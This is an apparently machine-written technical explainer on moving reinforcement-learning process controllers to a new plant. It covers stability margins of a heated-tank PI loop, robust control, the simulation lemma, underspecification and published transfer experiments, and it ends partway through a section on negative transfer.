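# Moving a learned process controller to a new plant: why it may fail, and how that can be checked

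## What a learned plant controller does, and what changes at a new site

A learned process controller is software that reads a plant's sensors and chooses control actions using a rule learned in training, rather than one written by an engineer as in a conventional controller. The plant can be a chemical reactor, a distillation column, a factory's heating network or a large building's cooling system. The learned rule, called a policy, is usually a neural network. It is usually trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the results of the policy's actions and adjusts the network to make better-scoring actions more likely.

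The policy is trained on one plant, the source plant, or on a computer model of it. An owner may later want to run it on a target plant, such as a sister factory, another building, or the same installation after a refit. The source and target never match exactly. A poor match can raise the energy bill somewhat, make operation unstable, or put people or equipment in danger if other protection also fails.

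### The layers of plant control

A learned policy is normally one layer of a larger control system. The lowest layer consists of feedback loops, each holding one measured quantity at a target value, called the setpoint. For example, a loop that keeps a tank at 70 °C compares the thermometer reading with 70 °C and adjusts a steam valve based on the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. A controller that uses these three terms is called a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller; a PI controller leaves out the last term. According to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), PID controllers dominate this layer but depend on good tuning, which is hard to achieve where the process is complex or changes over time.

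Supervisory control sits above the loops, choosing their setpoints and deciding which machines run. In many plants it consists of fixed rules, such as starting the second boiler when the tank falls below 60 °C and stopping it above 75 °C. A plant with a good mathematical model can use model predictive control (MPC) instead. The controller uses the model to compute the best series of future actions, carries out the first, takes new measurements and repeats. MPC can handle limits on temperature or pressure explicitly, but it needs heavy computation when the model is difficult. A learned policy can do the same job. Most of its computation happens beforehand, in training, and in operation it only has to turn current readings into setpoints.

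*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a working learned controller at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's hot-water network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity together, a gas boiler and a controllable heat store. Every three minutes, the controller's learned policy picks one of three settings for each of these four units. A programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs the equipment, still sequences the pumps and valves and regulates local temperatures. If the water in the middle of a separate buffer tank leaves the range from 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rule-based control takes over until the temperature is back within limits.

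Local loops of this kind shield a supervisory policy from some differences between plants. If the policy sets a water temperature of 70 °C, the loop adjusts the valve to reach it, whatever the make of valve. But the loops are also part of the plant that the policy controls, and Lademann and colleagues note that manufacturers often provide no detailed information about the loops' logic. Two sites with the same boilers may therefore respond differently to the same setpoint.

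Operators come next. When a reading leaves its normal range, an alarm calls on them to act, and they sometimes do the wrong thing or nothing. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* contrasts this with a relief valve, which needs no human decision. According to *Control systems*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator, operators typically fail to take the correct action one in ten times that it is needed, and one in a hundred at best. The guidance is undated and old (it lists parts of the standard IEC 61508 as drafts), so its figures are better read as orders of magnitude.

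The safety instrumented system is an automatic layer, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that comes after the operators and before mechanical devices such as relief valves. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* explains that it acts when the control system and the operators have both failed to keep the process within safe limits. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit, and an interlock blocks a control action that could start a hazard. HSE asks for these protections to be independent enough of the ordinary control system that one fault does not disable both. Unless the ordinary system meets the requirements for safety equipment, HSE allows a plant's owner to claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours for it, or about eleven years of continuous running. A policy that fits its plant badly can trigger the protective layers more often than their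 designers assumed.

### How training produces a policy

The mathematics is compact. Let x be the state of the plant (temperatures, concentrations, which machines are on), u the control action and d the disturbances that nobody chooses, such as the weather. The plant moves from one time step to the next by

x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), d(t) ).

Each step has a cost φ, which may combine the energy bill with penalties for missing a temperature target. Training searches for the policy with the lowest expected total cost, the sum of γᵗ·φ over all future steps t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. Bloor and colleagues minimise costs, whereas many authors maximise rewards, but only the sign differs. In Darmstadt, the cost used in training combines spending on gas, electricity and maintenance with penalties for temperature deviations, frequent switching and short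 engine runs.

The function f usually comes from a simulator. The policy tries an action, the simulator returns the next state and the cost, and the training algorithm adjusts the network, repeating this over many simulated days. Mistakes in simulation don't harm a real plant, but the policy also adapts to the simulator's errors. The Darmstadt team calibrated their simulator against measurements and matched accumulated electrical energy to within 6% and gas to within 5% over two days. Even so, several calibrated parameters reached the edge of their permitted range, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining model or measurement error.

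Training on the plant itself avoids the simulator's errors, but the algorithm learns by trying actions whose results are still unknown, which can be expensive or dangerous on a running process. Training this way is also slow. Each Darmstadt training episode covers seven days, so a thousand of them on the real network would take about nineteen years.

The remaining possibility is offline RL, which learns from stored operating data without trying anything new. The records contain only the actions that past controllers and operators took, so the algorithm has to extrapolate the cost of any other action. Because it selects actions with low estimated costs, it tends to settle on those whose cost it has underestimated. Conservative Q-Learning, a standard remedy, raises the estimated cost of actions that are missing from the records. *HOFLON* (2025) lists other remedies, which keep the new policy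 close to past behaviour.

Records are also of limited use for checking a policy before anyone switches it on. The basic technique reweights past results by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. But most industrial controllers always take the same action for the same readings, so the weight falls to zero wherever the new policy would have acted differently and, as Bloor and colleagues note, the estimate carries no information. The technique also assumes that the plant has not changed since the recording, so one plant's records can't be used without adjustment to judge performance on another.

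### Distribution shift, and what differs between sites

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in which the policy is used. Bloor and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the difference in offline RL between the behaviour that produced the records and the behaviour of the policy learned from them. The wider sense is the relevant one for a move between plants, because the plant changes as well. A neural network returns an output for any readings, and the output looks the same whether or not the training data included similar ones.

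Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) describe learned policies as brittle to changes in dynamics (how the plant responds), action spaces (what the controller can do), observation spaces (what it can measure) or goals (what its owner wants). Their paper, *Building2Building*, presents a collection of simulated buildings for testing transfer. For process plants, changes in feed and climate form a fifth class. Suppose a policy has learned to run a cooling plant with two chillers, the machines that cool the water for a building's air conditioning, and its owner installs it somewhere else.

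The function f describes how the equipment behaves. At the first site, raising pump speed by a tenth cools the supply water by 2 °C, starting after two minutes. At the second, which has longer pipes and more water, the same increase cools it by 1 °C, starting after six minutes. The process gain has halved and the dead time has tripled. A policy tuned to the two-minute delay adds more cooling when the temperature has not changed by then, and later has to reverse it. In bad cases the temperature swings without settling. Capacity can also differ, and a smaller chiller may be unable to reach a setpoint that was routine at the first site. Fouling, the dirt that builds up on heat-exchange surfaces and reduces heat transfer, can differ too. Because it builds up over time, a plant's behaviour also drifts away from its own training data.

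The disturbances d include feed and climate. A cooling plant releases heat into the outside air, and a policy trained through Danish summers was not trained on conditions like a humid night in Singapore. In a chemical plant, the equivalent is raw material from another supplier that contains more water or has a different reactivity.

The policy receives only sensor readings, not x itself. At the new site, the thermometer may be at the top of the tank, where hot water collects, instead of in the middle. Even with three thermometers per store, the Darmstadt team could not determine accurately how much heat a store held. Units may also differ. Water at 7 °C is at 44.6 °F, and a policy trained in Celsius will call for maximum cooling if it receives 44.6. That error shows within minutes, but a thermometer that reads one degree too high may go unnoticed for years while the plant overcools at the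 owner's expense.

The available actions may also differ. If the second building has three chillers, a network trained on two has no output for the third. Each added unit also multiplies the number of possible combinations. The Darmstadt policy selects one of three settings for each of four units, which gives 81 combinations, and a fifth unit would raise that to 243. Someone has to redesign the output and train at least that part of the network from scratch, or leave the extra machine under separate control.

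Limits and objectives can change while the hardware stays the same. The Darmstadt network needs water at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when it only heats the building, and the permitted range for the buffer tank also differs. A policy trained only for the building would supply the production lines with water that is too cold. Prices matter too. Learning to store heat for the hours when electricity is expensive has little value at a site that pays a flat rate.

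### Why a mismatch matters so much

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Facilitating Reinforcement Learning for Process Control Using Transfer Learning* that conventional deep RL (RL with large neural networks) is sensitive to mismatch between model and plant and tends to generalise poorly from one scenario to another. They count a new setpoint or a changed plant parameter as a new scenario, so the problem can arise even without a move to another site. The paper is a short perspective with no experiments, and it doesn't quantify this sensitivity.

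A simple inequality in *Amortized Feedback Planning* (2026) helps here. Compare a new controller with an old one. Suppose that the model's estimate of the running cost is wrong by at most e₁ for the new controller and by at most e₀ for the old one. Then

real saving ≥ simulated saving − (e₁ + e₀).

A saving in simulation guarantees a saving on the plant only if it is larger than the simulation's errors in the two controllers' costs added together. In the Darmstadt simulation, the policy ran the network at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and the fixed rules at 8.8, a saving of 1.6. On the real network, the policy cost 8.6 and the rules 8.3, so the saving became a loss of 0.3. The simulated and real figures differ by 1.4 for the policy and 0.5 for the rules, a total of 1.9, which is more than the simulated saving. The simulated test lasted 90 days and the real one three, and they started from different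 temperatures, so model error probably does not account for all of the gap. However, this model was calibrated to the same plant the policy then ran on, and a model of a different plant would normally be less accurate.

### Moving the policy, or only the method

"Transfer" can mean two different things. In policy transfer, engineers move the trained network itself to the target plant. In method transfer, they reuse only the algorithm, the form of the cost function and their experience, and train a new policy on the target plant's own data or simulator. A supplier who retrains at each of ten sites and succeeds at all ten has good evidence for the method, but very little evidence about how the network from the first site would perform if it ran unchanged at an eleventh.

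Policy transfer has two main forms. In zero-shot transfer, the policy runs on the target with no further training there. This can work when the training model is close enough to the target. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained on an accurate model stabilised laboratory hardware directly, while one trained on a poor approximation seemed successful in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory. In fine-tuning, training continues with data from the target. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version for a chemical reactor. The policy first learns on a model of the process. During operation, a PI controller keeps the actual control action equal to the one the policy recommends, and further training uses measurements from the process to correct for errors in the model.

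Some designs can adapt to a new process without retraining. Bloor and colleagues describe work by McClement and others, who trained a network on a wide range of simulated processes so that it could tune PI controllers on processes that were not in its training. The network has a memory and uses ordinary measurements to adjust to each new process. This approach is related to domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many simulated variants of a plant so that it tolerates the differences. With either method, a process far outside the simulated range may need additional data.

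According to Lin and colleagues, the most common approach is to train in a source setting and fine-tune in the target. In their leading example, the source is a simulator and the target is the real process. Much of what the literature calls transfer is therefore a move from a model to the plant it represents, which provides only indirect evidence about moving between two plants.

Moving a trained policy to a new plant can save a company money. *Safe Transfer-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) lists heavy computation, long training, and the difficulty of keeping the process safe during training as problems with learning from scratch. Knowledge from a related task shortens the learning. At many sites, engineering time is probably the larger expense. Lademann and colleagues say that building and validating an accurate simulator takes substantial effort,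 and any major change to the plant may mean revising the simulator, finding suitable training settings again, and retraining the policy. Their research factory also has far more sensors than industrial energy systems usually have. A company with forty similar plants would like to pay for all this work only once, but a site with too little data to train a policy also has too little to show how it differs from the source plant.

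Industry still makes little use of learned controllers. Bloor and colleagues find a persistent gap between success in simulation and deployment in industry, and suggest that the cause is perhaps the amount of trial data that RL needs. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* likewise lists sampling efficiency and generalisability among the outstanding challenges. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) instead blame the lack of any principled test of whether a finished policy is safe to switch on. Both explanations apply to moving a controller to a new plant.

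There is more agreement about where a learned policy belongs. *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, a 2023 conference presentation, held that deep RL was unlikely to replace PID or MPC but might help tune controllers and advise operators. Bloor and colleagues also expect RL to add to existing control more than replace it. For well-understood plants, they place it in the supervisory layer, above proven control loops. Their survey includes learned controllers on real processes, among them one for the acidity of open algae reactors and one for temperatures in an industrial distillation column. Both relied on fine-tuning during operation, and the survey presents neither as a policy transferred from another plant.

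## Why a controller that is stable on one plant can be unstable on another

A feedback controller responds to an error only after it has appeared, and a response that is too large or too late for the plant creates a new error. Whether these errors shrink or grow depends on both the controller and the plant, so the same settings can hold a temperature steady at one site and make it swing at another. For a simple plant, the point at which errors start to grow can be calculated with a few lines of arithmetic.

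### A heated tank with twice the gain and twice the dead time

Suppose steam heats a tank through a valve. Opening the valve by one percentage point eventually raises the temperature by 1 °C, so the process gain is 1. The temperature doesn't change during the first minute, which is the dead time. It then covers about 63% of the change in the next 10 minutes, which is the time constant. A PI controller with a gain of 5 and an integral time of 10 minutes opens the valve by five points for each degree of error and, while the error lasts, adds another five points per degree every 10 minutes.

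Control engineers write s for the rate of change over time, 1/s for accumulation over time, and e^(−s) for a delay of one minute. In this notation

plant = e^(−s) / (10s + 1)

controller = 5·(10s + 1) / (10s)

loop = controller × plant = 0.5·e^(−s) / s.

The two (10s + 1) terms cancel because the integral time equals the time constant. That leaves a delay and an accumulation.

The accumulation delays a small oscillation by a quarter of a cycle as it goes round the loop, and the dead time delays it further. If the two delays add up to half a cycle, each correction arrives when the error has already changed sign, and makes it larger. In this loop that happens to an oscillation with a period of four minutes, because the one-minute dead time is then a quarter of a cycle. The oscillation's frequency ω is π/2, or 1.57 radians per minute, and the accumulation multiplies its size by 0.5/ω, or 0.318.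 Each trip round the loop therefore reduces the oscillation to about a third of its size, so it dies out. The loop's gain could rise by a factor of 1/0.318, or 3.14, before the oscillation stopped dying out, and this factor is called the gain margin.

Di Ruscio (2010), in *On Tuning PI Controllers for Integrating Plus Time Delay Systems*, derives the same loop and finds a gain margin of exactly π for every plant tuned this way. The loop also stays stable with extra dead time of up to 2.14 times the original, if nothing else changes. Di Ruscio gives 2 to 5 as the typical range for gain margins, and B. Wayne Bequette's textbook *Process Control* recommends at least 2.5, so the source plant's controller is well tuned by either standard.

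The table shows what happens when the owner moves this controller, with its settings unchanged, to plants with a different gain or dead time.

| Target plant | Process gain | Dead time | Loop | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 1 | 1 min | 0.5·e^(−s)/s | 3.14 |
| Gain doubled | 2 | 1 min | e^(−s)/s | 1.57 |
| Dead time doubled | 1 | 2 min | 0.5·e^(−2s)/s | 1.57 |
| Both doubled | 2 | 2 min | e^(−2s)/s | 0.79 |

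A margin below 1 means the oscillation grows. With both quantities doubled, the temperature swings with a period of about seven and a half minutes, and each swing is nearly twice as large as the one before. After half an hour the swings are about thirteen times their original size, unless the valve has reached its end stops.

If the gain changes by a factor g and the dead time by a factor d, the margin is 3.14/(g·d), and the loop is stable as long as g·d stays below 3.14. The controller therefore passes a test on a simulated plant with twice the gain, and another on one with twice the dead time, with some margin left each time. It fails on a plant with both differences, because g·d is then 4. Testing one difference at a time can miss this failure.

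Considering only the change in dead time can also raise a false alarm. In the earlier example of two cooling plants, the second had half the gain of the first and three times the dead time. Tripling the dead time alone would cut this loop's margin to 1.05, close to instability. With the gain halved as well, the margin is a comfortable 2.1.

Halving the tank's time constant to 5 minutes, with everything else as at the source, also reduces the margin, to about 1.64. This is nearly the same effect as doubling the gain because, when the time constant is much longer than the dead time, suitable settings depend mainly on the ratio of gain to time constant (Skogestad and Grimholt, 2012, *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*).

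How much mismatch a controller tolerates also depends on how aggressively it was tuned at the original plant. For a plant that only delays and accumulates its input, Di Ruscio calculates that the classic Ziegler–Nichols settings leave a gain margin of 1.85, and that the loop becomes unstable if the dead time alone grows by more than 56%. Skogestad and Grimholt remark that a visit to a process plant will usually reveal many poorly tuned PID controllers, so a controller may not have had a good margin even at the original plant.

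Retuning solves the problem in this example. Skogestad and Grimholt derive the formula for the controller's gain, which is the time constant divided by the product of the process gain and twice the dead time. At the source plant it gives 10/(1 × 2) = 5. At the plant with double the process gain and dead time it gives 10/(2 × 4) = 1.25, a quarter of the old value, and the margin returns to 3.14. (Their complete rule would also shorten the source plant's integral time to 8 minutes, for faster recovery from disturbances.) Measuring the new plant takes one step change of the valve and a recording about ten times as long as the dead time, or about twenty minutes in this case. This is a small example of method transfer, because the tuning rule works at both plants even though the gain of 5 works only at the first.

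### The slope of a learned policy

A neural network has no gain setting that an engineer can read off and divide by four. It does have a slope. If a temperature reading rises by a small amount, the network's output changes by roughly that amount times the local slope, and this slope plays the part of the controller's gain. Suppose that a network takes over the PI controller's job and that its response near the operating point is h times as steep. The condition for stability becomes

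h · g · d < 3.14.

The slope of a learned controller's response usually varies with the readings. A network could match the PI controller at 70 °C and be twice as steep at 60 °C, where it trained less. At 60 °C the loop gain on the source plant is then already twice what it would be with the PI controller, and doubling the process gain brings it to 1.27 times the stability limit. Training does not discourage steep responses unless the cost function or the simulator penalises them. On a source plant with a short dead time, a steep policy may score better because it corrects errors faster.

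Some policies have no useful slope because their output jumps. The Darmstadt controller, for example, picks one of three settings for each unit. With such a controller, extra gain or dead time makes the temperature overshoot the switching point by more, so the swings get wider.

A policy can score well in training and still fail after a small change in the plant. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show this on a textbook problem in which the plant is unstable by itself and the controller receives one noisy measurement. A search from 30,000 random starting points found a policy that scored about 8% worse than the theoretical optimum, but the control loop became unstable if the plant's gain rose by 1.1% or fell by 3.7%. The optimal controller failed after a rise of only 0.07%, so a longer search would not have solved the problem.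 Venkataraman and Seiler warn that such a policy might fail on nominally identical machines because of manufacturing tolerances.

The example is extreme. A heated tank is stable by itself and tolerates far more error, and the policy had four adjustable numbers, whereas a neural network has thousands. But the example shows that a policy can score well and still have a poor stability margin. The paper's remedy was to add random perturbations at the plant's input during training. Larger perturbations made the policy more robust but reduced its performance somewhat.

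Equipment that the model leaves out, such as a slow valve or sensor, has a similar effect. *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines controllers designed without knowledge of an extra lag in the plant. The designer has to weaken the controller to keep the required stability margins, which makes its response much slower. This loss of performance was larger for model-free RL, which learns a policy directly from trial data, than for RL that first fits a model.

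### What robust control theory can guarantee

Robust control is the branch of control theory that deals with plants known only approximately. The engineer describes a set of possible plants, usually a nominal one and the allowed variations around it. A controller has robust stability if it stabilises every plant in the set. For the heated tank, if the target's gain is at most 1.5 times the source's and its dead time at most twice the source's, then g·d is at most 3, and the PI controller stabilises every such plant. The worst of them has a margin of only 1.05, so good control is not guaranteed.

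More general guarantees rest on the small gain theorem. Roughly, if a signal always shrinks as it passes through the uncertain part of the plant and back round the loop, no allowed variation in the plant can make it grow. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) applies a version of this theorem to simultaneous changes in gain and timing. It multiplies the loop by a complex number f, whose size represents a change in gain and whose angle represents a change in phase, the position of an oscillation within its cycle. The disk margin is the size of the largest disc of values of f for which the loop stays stable.

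For the tank at the source, this calculation gives a disc that allows the gain to change by a factor of up to 2.6 if the phase stays the same, or the phase to change by up to 48 degrees if the gain stays the same. The separate gain and phase margins are larger, at 3.14 and 61 degrees, but they don't cover combined changes. When both quantities are doubled on the target, the loop has twice the gain and 45 degrees of extra lag at the frequency that matters. The disc contains either change alone but not both together.

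Seiler and colleagues also construct a loop that tolerates a doubled gain or 45 degrees of extra phase lag, but becomes unstable when both change slightly at once. Engineers seldom met such loops when they designed simple controllers by hand. Reinforcement learning and other automatic searches over a rich class of controllers can find them, because a search may improve the gain and phase margins while making the loop less robust to combined changes.

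These guarantees depend on correct limits for the differences, which are hard to obtain. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design the drives' controller. The model is accurate at low frequencies, but at higher ones the drives differ from it in gain and phase. Process plants vary much more than mass-produced drives. Fouling changes a plant's gain over months, and its valves stick. Other differences, such as a third chiller or a recycle pipe, change the structure of the plant and can't be represented by a factor that multiplies the old loop.

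Stability is also harder to check when the controller is a neural network, because the network is nonlinear. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) notes that gain and delay margins are easy to compute for linear systems, difficult for nonlinear models and impossible to compute without a model. It instead estimates them by experiment on the running system. But the stability of a nonlinear system is generally a local property, so an experiment at one operating point doesn't establish stability at another.

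One could instead take the network's gain to be its steepest slope anywhere in its range. If that slope is four times the PI controller's gain, h is 4 and the condition fails even on the source plant, where the policy may have run without trouble for a year. The condition can also hold for a loop that misbehaves, because a loop that is stable at each fixed slope can still misbehave when the slope changes as the plant's state changes.

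Most plants also have several loops that affect one another. Engineers often check stability by varying one channel at a time while keeping the others fixed. Seiler and colleagues call this overly optimistic because real differences occur in several channels at once. Methods that handle simultaneous variations need limits on how much each channel can vary. Wide limits, chosen for safety, tend to require a slow controller at every site, even those that closely resemble the source plant.

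### How much performance a small difference can cost

A policy can keep the target plant stable and still run it badly. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how much a policy's performance can differ between two plants. It uses rewards instead of costs. Each step gives a reward r between 0 and R_max, and γ discounts later rewards as it did later costs in training. The value V(x) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the policy starts from state x, and it is at most R_max/(1 − γ).

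Let P be the probabilities of the next state x′ on the source plant under the policy, and Q the probabilities on the target. V is the policy's value on the source and W its value on the target:

V(x) = r(x) + γ·Σ P(x′)·V(x′)

W(x) = r(x) + γ·Σ Q(x′)·W(x′).

Subtracting the second line from the first, and adding and subtracting γ·Σ Q(x′)·V(x′), gives

V(x) − W(x) = γ·Σ [P(x′) − Q(x′)]·V(x′) + γ·Σ Q(x′)·[V(x′) − W(x′)].

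The first sum depends on how much P and Q differ. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between them, which is the greatest difference in the probability that the two plants give to any set of next states. Moving a share ε of the probability from the best states to the worst changes an average of V by at most ε times the range of V, so the first sum is at most ε·R_max/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of later differences and can't exceed the largest difference D. Therefore

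D ≤ γ·ε·R_max/(1 − γ) + γ·D, and so D ≤ γ·R_max·ε/(1 − γ)².

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with an additional term for rewards that differ between the plants, as they might if electricity prices differed. If the rewards differ by up to ε_R per step, this term is ε_R/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, and the lemma's bound on the loss is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99. The lemma therefore does not rule out a controller scoring near 100 on one plant and near 1 on another, even if the plants' next-state distributions differ by only one percentage point of probability.

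Part of that pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that it counts another 1% of the probability as going wrong at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Their corrected limit for these numbers is 49.7, and it can't be improved because they give a pair of plants that reaches it. One plant earns 1 at every step forever. The other also earns 1 per step, but at each step it has a 1% chance of permanently earning nothing from then on, as if a trip had shut it down for good. At Darmstadt's three-minute steps, that trip would come after about five hours on average, so a difference that looks tiny in the formula can be serious on the plant.

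A limit that allows the policy to lose half its value is still a weak guarantee. The guarantee is weaker still for the comparison that matters to an owner, which is between the transferred policy and the best policy for the target plant. Lobel and Parr show that this gap can be twice as large if the transferred policy was the best one at the source, which raises the limit from 49.7 to 99.4 out of a possible 100. To guarantee a change of no more than about 1 when the same policy runs on both plants, ε has to fall to roughly one in ten thousand, and at that size the old and corrected limits nearly agree. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how people train simulators, since a tighter analysis of the gap won't provide it.

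Total variation can also be large when the difference between two process plants hardly matters. If the next temperature varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 °C, shifting its average by 0.025 °C gives ε = 0.01. Without randomness, two plants that go to 70.0 °C and 70.1 °C have no next state in common, so ε is 1 and the lemma guarantees nothing. Other results use the distance between the next states, which suits temperatures and flows better, but they need assumptions about how smoothly the plant responds.

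The lemma gives the worst case among all pairs of plants with the same ε, and most pairs do much better, so none of this predicts a large loss. In the earlier inequality for the Darmstadt factory, the lemma puts an upper limit on the errors e₁ and e₀. That limit is usually too large to confirm a saving of a few per cent, so confirming one requires measurements.

### Actions that always moved together

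The calculations so far assume that the policy or its model was right about the source plant. Sometimes the source data can't establish even that. Suppose that a cooling plant has two pumps, A and B, and that one signal has always set the speed of both. The records show that raising the signal by one step cools the water by 2 °C. If a and b are the separate effects of the pumps, all that anyone can learn from these records is

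a + b = 2.

The effects could be (2, 0), where only pump A has an effect, or (0, 2), where only pump B does. They could also be (1, 1) or (5, −3). All of these pairs predict every past record equally well. Ten years of records can't distinguish them any better than ten days can, because each record gives the same equation.

The target plant has a separate signal for each pump. If pump A goes up one step and pump B stays the same, the (2, 0) model predicts 2 °C of cooling and the (0, 2) model predicts none. A policy trained on the (2, 0) model would slow pump B to save electricity and rely on A. If B does the cooling, the water warms up, and the policy responds by speeding up A, which has no effect. In a more extreme case, from a field trial at two building cooling plants, a learned model's predictions did not depend on the control actions.

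Small accidental differences between the pumps' speeds help only a little. If their common speed varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the difference between their speeds varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate of a − b is twenty times as uncertain as the estimate of a + b, and reaching the same precision takes 400 times as many records. Changing each pump's speed separately for an hour would be far more informative, where the operators can do it safely.

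D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, study the same problem in large neural networks. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but wasn't used in training. They introduce the idea with a set of linear equations that has more unknowns than equations, like the pumps. They trained models several times, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The models did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests, which covered conditions missing from the ordinary ones. This happened in every application they examined, including medical imaging and the analysis of health records.

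D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch, in which training favours a rule that is wrong for the place of use. Models trained in the same way should show the same defects if the problem is a structural mismatch, but behave differently from one another if it is underspecification. A plant owner could test for underspecification by training ten policies that differ only in random seed and running them all on a simulation of the target plant. If the results vary widely, the source data have left something important undecided, and choosing the policy with the best score at the source is close to choosing at random. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all ten policies may share a mistake.

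In feedback control, a policy's actions change its next readings, so a detail that the source data left undecided could do more damage than it would in an image classifier, which predicts from fixed data. If two thermometers always agreed at the source plant, the policy may depend on either of them, and nobody finds out which until one is in a different position at the new plant. The data may also leave the policy's local slope undecided, meaning how much its action changes when a reading changes slightly. Two policies can score alike at the source plant because the temperature there rarely moved far, yet react with very different strength when the temperature moves further at a new plant.

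### Experiments with mismatched dynamics

If the risk came mainly from the training algorithm, an owner could reduce it by choosing another one. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three widely used algorithms on 18 standard simulated mechanical tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a jointed figure walk. PPO learns from fresh trials of the current policy, SAC also reuses stored trials, and TD-MPC2 learns a model and plans with it.

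Hamed and colleagues trained each algorithm on the nominal machine alone and with four widths of domain randomisation, which varied mass, damping, friction, length and actuator strength. In the narrowest range, mass and actuator strength varied by 15% either way. In the widest, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times its nominal value. They then ran the policies, without further training, on 15 machines close to nominal and on 15 with larger deviations, such as a mass 15 to 30% from nominal.

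No algorithm was consistently more robust than the others. Randomisation often helped all three, but wider ranges did not always help more. On a task in which a mechanical finger spins an object, policies trained on the narrowest range did well on the larger deviations, which were outside that range. For other combinations of task and algorithm, widening the range reduced performance. Hamed and colleagues suggest that wide variation makes the learning problem harder and gives the policy less experience with each kind of machine. A supplier therefore can't assume that a policy will work at a new site just because its training range included that site's values.

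The experiments cover only part of the problem in the heated tank. Actuator strength is similar to process gain, but it varied by at most 30% across the test machines, and the published ranges include no delay, so the experiments did not test higher gain combined with longer dead time. The transfer results also come from the best training run for each algorithm and training range. Given what D'Amour and colleagues found about random seeds, an owner who trains only once should expect worse transfer results.

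Hamed and colleagues also compared training times, which matter more to an owner who plans to retrain at every site. PPO needed more simulated trials than SAC and TD-MPC2 but often produced a good policy sooner, because it ran 2,048 simulations in parallel. The other two ran in their standard setups with a single simulation each, so PPO's lead might shrink if they also ran in parallel.

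## Tests on simulated chemical processes

Researchers often test learned process controllers on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. Feed flows in, a mixer keeps the contents uniform, product flows out, and fluid in a jacket around the vessel heats or cools it. The equations are short, but reaction rates rise steeply with temperature, so the process gain depends on the operating point. To test a transfer, a researcher trains a policy with one set of model parameters, changes some of them and runs the policy again. The researcher can also compare the unchanged policy, an adapted version of it, and a new policy trained from scratch on the changed process, which would be too expensive for most plant owners to do on a real plant.

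### Fine-tuning a pre-trained policy

*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* tests its fine-tuning scheme this way on a simulated 7.08 m³ reactor whose feed temperature varies randomly around 66 °C. The policy computes a recommended valve opening from the reactor and jacket temperatures. The reward penalizes opening the valve and missing the target concentration. The policy's reward averaged −0.84 on the reactor where it trained, compared with −0.90 for a similar controller that had learned only from steady-state data and −3.23 for a fixed jacket-temperature setpoint.

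The researchers then reduced the reactor's volume to 6.90 m³ and continued training. For comparison, they trained a new policy from scratch on the smaller reactor. They conclude that fine-tuning was safe and gave better economic results than starting again, but they show this in a graph and give no numbers.

At the simulated feed rate, material spends an average of 15.7 minutes in the original reactor and 15.3 in the smaller one, a difference of 2.5%. The PI controller on the heated tank stayed stable until its loop gain had roughly tripled, and a change this small would hardly affect a controller with a similar margin. The comparison also leaves out the pre-trained policy without fine-tuning, which may have done almost as well as the fine-tuned one.

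Fine-tuning assumes that the reward can be measured at the target plant. In this test the reward depends on the concentration in the reactor, which is withheld from the policy because, according to the paper, it is difficult to measure in real time. The simulator can still supply it to the training algorithm. A real site would need an analyser or laboratory samples, and each correction to the policy would have to wait for those measurements.

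The method also needs a policy that can run the target plant while collecting data. If the plant is already close to instability, the trial actions taken during training add to its swings. Fine-tuning can in principle be applied to any plant, because the policy can keep learning as long as data arrive, but in practice it is limited by how badly the plant runs, and for how long, before the policy improves.

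### When pre-training makes the result worse

Pre-training can make a policy perform worse than if it had been trained from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. Two recent examples come from robotics, where failed trials cost less than in a chemical plant.

*ADEPT* (2026) describes a policy that had learned to grasp objects and turn them to a required position. When its developers continued the training on a new task with PPO, which the reactor study also used, the success rate at turning objects fell to zero within a few updates. They attribute this to several mismatches between the two tasks, including a new reward function and additional observations. Both could also occur at a second plant, where a different electricity tariff could change the reward function and an extra thermometer could add an observation.

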